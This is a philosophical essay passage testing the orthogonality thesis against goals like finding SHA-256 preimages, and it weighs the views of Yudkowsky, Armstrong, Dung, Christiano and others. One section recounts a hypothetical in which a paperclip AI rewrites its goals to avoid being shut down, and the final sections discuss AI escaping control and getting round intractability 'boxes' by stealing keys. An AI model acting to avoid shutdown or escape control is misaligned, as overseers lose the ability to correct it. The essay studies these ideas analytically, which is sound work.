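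Preimages would be a problem for this version only if an agent had to be good at achieving a goal to have it. Some accounts of goals tend towards this requirement, because they identify an agent's goals from its behaviour. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung favours an account on which attributing a goal to a system means describing patterns in what it does.

Two machines could test the same strings in the same order, one looking for a preimage of the hash value $y_1$ and the other for a preimage of $y_2$. As long as both fail, an observer sees no difference between them. But if someone gives both machines a preimage of $y_1$, only the first will stop and print it. So the goal affects behaviour, and for it to do so a machine only needs to be able to recognise a right answer, which is easy.

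Yudkowsky's agent that wants the hash of the universe's quantum state to be zero is a harder case. It can't recognise success, so nothing it does would distinguish it from an agent that wanted the hash to be one. Someone who identifies goals by behaviour might reasonably deny that it has this goal, but someone could still find the goal in its program.

Dung argues that developers can train a system to become excellent at optimizing more or less any reward function, but adds in a footnote that the reward must not be too sparse. A system rewarded only for finding a preimage would almost certainly never earn a reward, so training would have nothing to reinforce. An agent with this goal is still possible, but developers would have to supply the goal in some other way, such as by writing it into the program.

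### Whether equal intelligence means equal success

The claim that equally intelligent agents succeed equally at all goals is false, and showing this doesn't require cryptography. An agent that wants to make ten paperclips will do better than an equally intelligent one that wants to make ten galaxies. Hash preimages add a gap in success that remains however intelligent both agents become.

It's hard to find anyone who holds this view. Yudkowsky's hash example contradicts it directly. Bostrom remarks in passing that an agent could be superintelligent without being fully rational about means and ends in every domain. Dung comes closer when he describes intelligence as "the ability to attain arbitrary goals", which taken literally would include finding preimages. But his argument requires only that this ability doesn't limit which goals an agent can have, and his footnote about sparse rewards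 shows that he doesn't expect success at everything.

Armstrong admits in *General purpose intelligence* that the thesis "taken literally, is false". One of his examples is an agent that wants to prove a statement constructed to be unprovable for the more intelligent being it would become. He then challenges critics of his narrower version to produce a goal $G$. It must be one that no efficient real-world algorithm can have, and a being with unlimited resources must fail if it tries to design such an algorithm. It must also be one that a rich and highly motivated human society could not achieve, and that no pattern of reinforcement learning could train an efficient intelligence to follow. Armstrong calls these "extraordinarily strong claims".

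Finding preimages for random inputs seems to meet the challenge. If "efficient" means successful, every condition on the list follows from an ordinary cryptographic conjecture. Even the being with unlimited resources would fail to build a successful agent, because it would have to fit the answers to about $2^{256}$ possible puzzles into a machine small enough for our world. Finding a preimage for a single fixed hash value would not meet the challenge, because the being could find one by brute force and build an agent that already knew it.

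Armstrong has a good reply, though, because he defines efficiency as the ability to solve problems in general with limited knowledge and resources. An agent that wants preimages can be as efficient in this sense as any other, since it could design chips, run companies or prove theorems whenever that would help its search. Unlike the other conditions in the list, the one about a motivated society concerns achieving $G$ rather than being good at solving problems. Including it was a slip, but Armstrong's argument doesn't depend on it.

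### Paid and unpaid searchers

Yudkowsky's strong form of the thesis compares an agent that wants a goal for its own sake with one that pursues it for payment. Hash preimages do not refute it, because both agents fail to find them.

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* argues for the thesis in a way that shows why. For every mind that could work out how to make tiny titanium cubes if paid enough, there is another possible mind in which the same calculations directly control its actions. This argument assumes that the first mind can already do the calculations. If no mind can work out how to find preimages, there are no such calculations to control the second mind's actions, and the argument does not apply to this goal.

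Preimages don't count against Yudkowsky's strong form, but they don't support it either. Suppose that wanting something hopeless for its own sake made an agent waste half its time. Its chance of finding a preimage would be half that of an agent paid to search for one, far below the 95% efficiency that Yudkowsky suggested as a standard. But both chances would be too small for any experiment to detect the difference by counting successes.

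An easier hash puzzle would make a better test. Two agents could each control a tenth of the world's Bitcoin mining power, one wanting the bitcoins and the other wanting small hash values for their own sake. Each should win about 5,250 blocks a year. If the second agent were 5% worse at buying electricity, designing chips and keeping its machines running, it would win about 260 fewer, whereas chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 100. Strong orthogonality predicts that the second agent's goal would cause no such shortfall.

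### One planner for every objective

*Orthogonality is expensive*, a blog post about machine learning, says that orthogonality might mean either that designers could build a capable system for any goal or that a single system could switch between arbitrary goals while running. Switching would be easy for a planner whose objective can be replaced, but planning from scratch at every step takes an enormous amount of computation. Many practical systems instead learn directly which actions tend to earn reward. This takes much less computation, but what they have learned may be useless if the reward changes.

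The post concludes that full flexibility requires too many resources to be the normal case. That is a strong objection to the idea of one fast planner for every objective, but not to Bostrom's or Yudkowsky's thesis, which would allow a different design for each goal. A commenter made much the same point.

Preimages show that no planner can be fast at everything, but they are weaker evidence against the claim that a general planner can keep up with specialists. Levin's universal search stays within a constant factor of the best possible method, although the constant is usually astronomical. Against SHA-256, brute force is about as fast as the best known specialised attack. On a 2,048-bit RSA number, by contrast, trying every divisor can take about $2^{907}$ times as many steps as the number field sieve. Factoring is therefore a better example for showing that general planners are inefficient.

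Cryptography can also make an otherwise simple task impossible for every learner. The appendix to *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2019) uses hash functions to construct extreme cases in which what an agent sees hides the information it needs. For example, a game's screen might show only a hash of the current position. A learner can memorise the hashes if there are only a thousand positions. But if there are $2^{256}$ equally likely positions and the right move depends on their details, it will almost never see the same hash twice and cannot work out the position from it. A specialist would do no better with the hashes than a planner that might play brilliantly if the screen showed the position itself.

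*Lies, Damned Lies, and the Orthogonality Thesis* claims to refute the thesis on different grounds. It argues that an agent's intelligence depends on its body, which for software includes the machine that interprets it. Changing the machine that AIXI runs on can make it perform arbitrarily well or badly, and any body suits some goals better than others. This is a good reason to doubt that one agent could be equally good at everything. But it is compatible with Yudkowsky's comparison, because a paid agent and an unpaid one could both have whatever body is best for a given goal.

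### Versions that depend on the environment

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) uses "strong" and "weak" in yet another way. In its strong version, more or less any level of intelligence is compatible with more or less any final goal in every environment. In its weak version, each combination only has to be possible in some environment.

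Their counterexamples are about whether an AI keeps its goal. In one, an AI that wants only paperclips realises that its programmers will probably switch it off. It could promise to look after them, but they would have no reason to believe it, since it would want to break the promise once it was powerful. So it rewrites its own goals to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want, and later makes the code easy for them to inspect. This change serves its original goal, because it can't make paperclips if it is switched off. A less intelligent AI might not have thought of this, so the AI's goals come to depend on its intelligence.

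Miller and colleagues think the full thesis holds for an AI that is far more powerful than everyone around it. An AI with a few strong rivals would probably change its goals somewhat. Among many equals competing on the edge of survival, it would give up almost all of its original goal in favour of one that helped it survive. As they acknowledge, these examples count against only the strong version of the thesis. Bostrom had already listed trustworthiness among the reasons an agent might have to change its final goals.

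An agent that wanted preimages could make the same bargain. It might give up half its interest in preimages in return for a million times more computing power, and would then be far more likely to find one. The argument doesn't depend on the goal being hard, and it works just as well for paperclips.

Hardness matters only if "compatible" means that the agent can achieve its goal. On that reading, the strong version fails for preimages in our world. The weak version still holds, because one can imagine an environment that contains a machine for inverting SHA-256, or one in which $2^{256}$ steps of computation are feasible. By contrast, an agent that wanted a number of apples to be both even and odd could not achieve its goal in any environment.

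The bargaining story is also a more serious problem for Yudkowsky's strong form than preimages are. An agent that frightens other people may have to give up part of its goal, while one that wants what they want can keep all of its goal. That looks like a special difficulty in continuing to want paperclips, and Yudkowsky says such difficulties would count against him. His best reply is that the agent changes its goal because that leads to more paperclips, so at least its performance doesn't suffer.

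### Whether the thesis is empty

Geraschenko (2016), the sceptical commenter on Arbital's page, thought that defenders of the thesis rely on a "true-but-useless" version and then use an implausible one to draw conclusions. One of Geraschenko's test cases is an agent with circular preferences, which prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. It would pay a little for each swap and end up where it began, but poorer. Proponents had told Geraschenko that circular preferences don't count as goals. But if they can exclude those, a better understanding of intelligence might exclude many others. One argument for the thesis is that there are so many possible minds that some must have any given goal. Geraschenko compared this to arguing that there are so many whole numbers that one must have two different prime factorisations.

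Yudkowsky replied that he brought up the number of possible minds only to loosen people's intuitions, and that his later arguments don't extend to circular preferences. One of those arguments is that an agent has a reason to preserve its present goal, since a future self with a different goal would do less to achieve it. He added that the conclusions he cares about hold even if every agent has non-circular preferences, because a friendly AI and a paperclip maximizer would both still be possible.

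Hash preimages suggest a related objection, that no failure could refute the thesis if a defender can excuse every failure by calling the goal intractable. But this excuse works only if an agent paid to pursue the goal would fail too, and Yudkowsky doesn't extend it to special difficulties in keeping a goal or passing it on to successors.

Some critics believe they have found a difficulty of this kind. According to *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a highly intelligent agent that wants paperclips must translate the everyday idea of a paperclip into each new theory of physics it adopts. It must also resist changes to itself that would make its motives more useful in competition. A rival that wanted only to become more capable would have neither problem and might win.

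Not all of this counts against Yudkowsky. A contractor also has to work out what counts as a paperclip if it wants to be paid, so both agents have to do the work of translation. Protecting the goal from change is a greater burden for the agent that wants paperclips for their own sake, though nobody has measured that burden. The essay lists observations that would count against its view, such as AI systems that modify themselves but protect the arbitrary goals they started with. The two sides therefore disagree about something they could eventually check, which would be odd if the thesis were a tautology.

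An agent that wanted preimages would not have to reinterpret its goal as its understanding of physics changed, because whether a string has a given SHA-256 hash is a matter of arithmetic. This makes the goal unusually easy to keep, even though it is nearly impossible to achieve. An agent that wanted paperclips could make them easily but might find it harder to go on wanting them. That is a good reason to treat the difficulty of keeping a goal separately from the difficulty of achieving it, as Yudkowsky does.

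*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a related criticism about probability. It distinguishes three claims: that an intelligent AI could have harmful goals, that there is a substantial chance it will, and that intelligence and motivation are almost unrelated. The post argues that people defend the first and then talk as if they had established one of the others. In an informal poll, 14 of 16 respondents took the thesis to imply little or no relationship between intelligence and goals. In a differently worded poll, 10 of 13 took it to be about what is theoretically possible. These samples are tiny, but they suggest that the name confuses people. Preimages don't help with this confusion, because we can't infer which goals AI systems are likely to have from the fact that some goals are unachievable.

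### Christiano's doubts about efficiency

The only argument for the thesis that Christiano (2015) found robust is that agents with unlimited computing power can probably have any goal. He pointed out that this argument does not cover efficiency, and that real agents have limited resources. AIXI, which has unlimited computing power, could find a preimage at once, but a realistic agent probably never will. A real agent paid to find one would be just as limited, though, so this gap does not undermine Yudkowsky's comparison.

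Christiano's other objection was that people were looking at the wrong goal, because he thought that if the thesis fails, it is much more likely to fail for human values than for paperclips. On Arbital he suggested some ways this could happen. Some useful algorithms may be good only at controlling their own sensory input, such as a reward signal, and redirecting them towards anything else might take a constant share of an agent's resources. A complicated goal might also take more resources to pursue than a simple one. If a system devoted only a billionth of its memory and internal communication to its goal, the goal could guide its large-scale behaviour but not the details.

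The preimage goal is easy to state, and all the difficulty is in the search. Human values are much harder to write down, yet people satisfy them to some extent every day. Evidence that preimages are hard to find therefore has no bearing on Christiano's worry, which is whether a machine can efficiently pursue something complicated that it could in principle bring about.

Christiano called a small loss of efficiency "regrettable but far from catastrophic". Suppose two projects race to develop the most powerful AI, and each one's productivity varies randomly, typically by a factor of two. A project with a 5% handicap would still have about a 48% chance of being the more productive one. He was more concerned about people who assume that a method is 10% as effective as its rival when it is really 0.0001% as effective.

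### How large the exception is

Bostrom called his exceptions weak. Cannon (2012) disagrees in *How strong are constraints on intelligent purpose?*, arguing that if complicated goals need a lot of memory, then for any given agent there are innumerable goals too complicated for it to have.

Counting supports Cannon. Consider a goal that simply accepts some strings and rejects the rest. For strings of four bits there are 16 strings, so there are $2^{16}$, or 65,536, such goals. For strings of $n$ bits there are

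$$2^{2^n}.$$

Most of these goals have no short description, because there are far fewer short programs than goals. Fewer than one goal in a thousand has a description even ten bits shorter than a complete table of its verdicts. For strings of 33 bytes, that table has $2^{264}$ entries, far more than the number of atoms in the Earth, so no agent on Earth could hold a typical goal of this kind. Armstrong's version of the thesis excludes goals that are too big to write down, which rules out nearly all of these goals regardless of how hard they are to achieve.

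A goal with no pattern can still be easy. If half of all strings succeed, the first guess has an even chance. If every string gets a random score, an agent can expect to find one in the top 1% after about 100 tries. Intelligence gives no advantage in these cases, but an agent can succeed without it. By the no-free-lunch theorem, which *Orthogonality is expensive* cites, all search methods that never repeat a guess do equally well when averaged over all possible scoring functions.

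A goal is hard for any agent, however intelligent, if success is rare and failed attempts give no clues. Suppose an agent has to find a secret string of 256 bits. If each guess earns a point for every correct bit, the agent can start with all zeros, change one bit at a time and see whether the score goes up. It will know the whole string after at most 257 guesses. If only a perfect guess scores, the agent will need about $2^{255}$ guesses on average. The secret is equally long in both cases, but in the first the agent can learn from partly correct guesses.

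Cryptographic hashes are exceptional because they have short descriptions but are designed to behave like enormous random tables. A goal based on one can therefore be simple enough for any agent to hold, yet provide nothing to guide a search.

Whether there are many such goals depends on how one counts. SHA-256 alone provides $2^{256}$ of them, one for each hash value. But suppose we give each goal a weight of $2^{-L}$, where $L$ is the length of its description in bits, as Legg and Hutter do with environments. If describing SHA-256 and the task takes $c$ bits, naming the hash value takes another 256. The weights of all the goals add up to

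$$2^{256} \times 2^{-(c+256)} = 2^{-c}.$$

Together they count for no more than one ordinary goal with a description of $c$ bits, where $c$ is probably a few thousand. But they are only one family, and many other short programs might define goals that are just as hard. Nobody knows what share of all short descriptions those programs make up.

Most goals that people describe differ from finding preimages or breaking secure ciphers. People want to cure diseases, win elections or make paperclips, and in each case some approaches work better than others and partial success is informative. This is because people tend to take up projects on which they can see a way to make progress. Adding a hard puzzle to another goal also makes that goal hopeless less often than one might expect. An agent that gets one point for each paperclip and one for a preimage can achieve almost everything it wants. The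 whole goal becomes hopeless only if the agent values the paperclips on condition that it also finds a preimage.

### What the case for AI risk needs

The philosophers Müller and Cannon say the standard argument that AI threatens human survival has two premises. One is that AI may become superintelligent and escape human control. The other is the thesis that "any level of intelligence can go along with any goal". They mainly object to how the argument uses the word "intelligence". According to Dung, they think the thesis is false in the sense of the word that the argument needs. Hard goals might seem to provide a simpler objection, since finding hash preimages is a counterexample if "go along with" means "achieve".

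But the argument for AI risk doesn't need the thesis to hold for every goal. As Dung notes, the orthogonality thesis may well be stronger than the claim that a superintelligence could have bad goals, and the second claim is the one that matters for risk. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses the thesis for a similarly modest point, that training a system to be very good at means-ends reasoning doesn't guarantee that it will care about human welfare or be averse to power. That point matters only if a highly capable AI could have, and make progress on, at least one harmful goal. Turning forests and cities into factories is such a goal, since it is mostly an engineering problem.

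No AI will do what is computationally infeasible, and some people hope that this will protect us. A post by the investment firm Pebblebed argues that intractable problems can serve as boxes "that no intelligence can escape", and that AI systems will often run into them naturally. But such a box works only if every route to harm involves solving the hard problem. An AI that can't break a cipher may still be able to steal the key, and an AI that wants land or electricity may not need to break a cipher at all.

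*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* mentions the idea that an AI with great power would probably achieve its final goals, and that these might be catastrophic. An AI that wanted only preimages would probably not achieve its final goal even with great power, but like Minsky's machine it could still be dangerous. The page on *Instrumental Convergence* in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* describes the general danger as indifference rather than malice. So only the harmful goal has to be tractable, and it may be just a means to a final goal that the AI never achieves.

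None of this shows that such an AI is likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* is right that the possibility of harmful goals is almost no evidence of their probability, which depends on how developers train their systems. Preimages are only slightly relevant to that question. A system can't learn anything from rewards it never earns, so training will mostly instil goals on which the system has had some success. This excludes hopeless goals, but it doesn't favour harmless goals over harmful ones.

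Arbital uses the thesis to argue that it is possible to build a nice AI and that an AI built badly won't decide to become nice by itself. The first claim requires more of the thesis, because an AI must be able to hold and efficiently pursue one particular goal, the welfare of people and other sentient beings, whereas the second requires only that it can do so for some harmful goal. Preimages give no reason to doubt that an AI can pursue that particular goal efficiently, but Christiano's objection does, and he expected most plausible failures of the thesis to be bad news.
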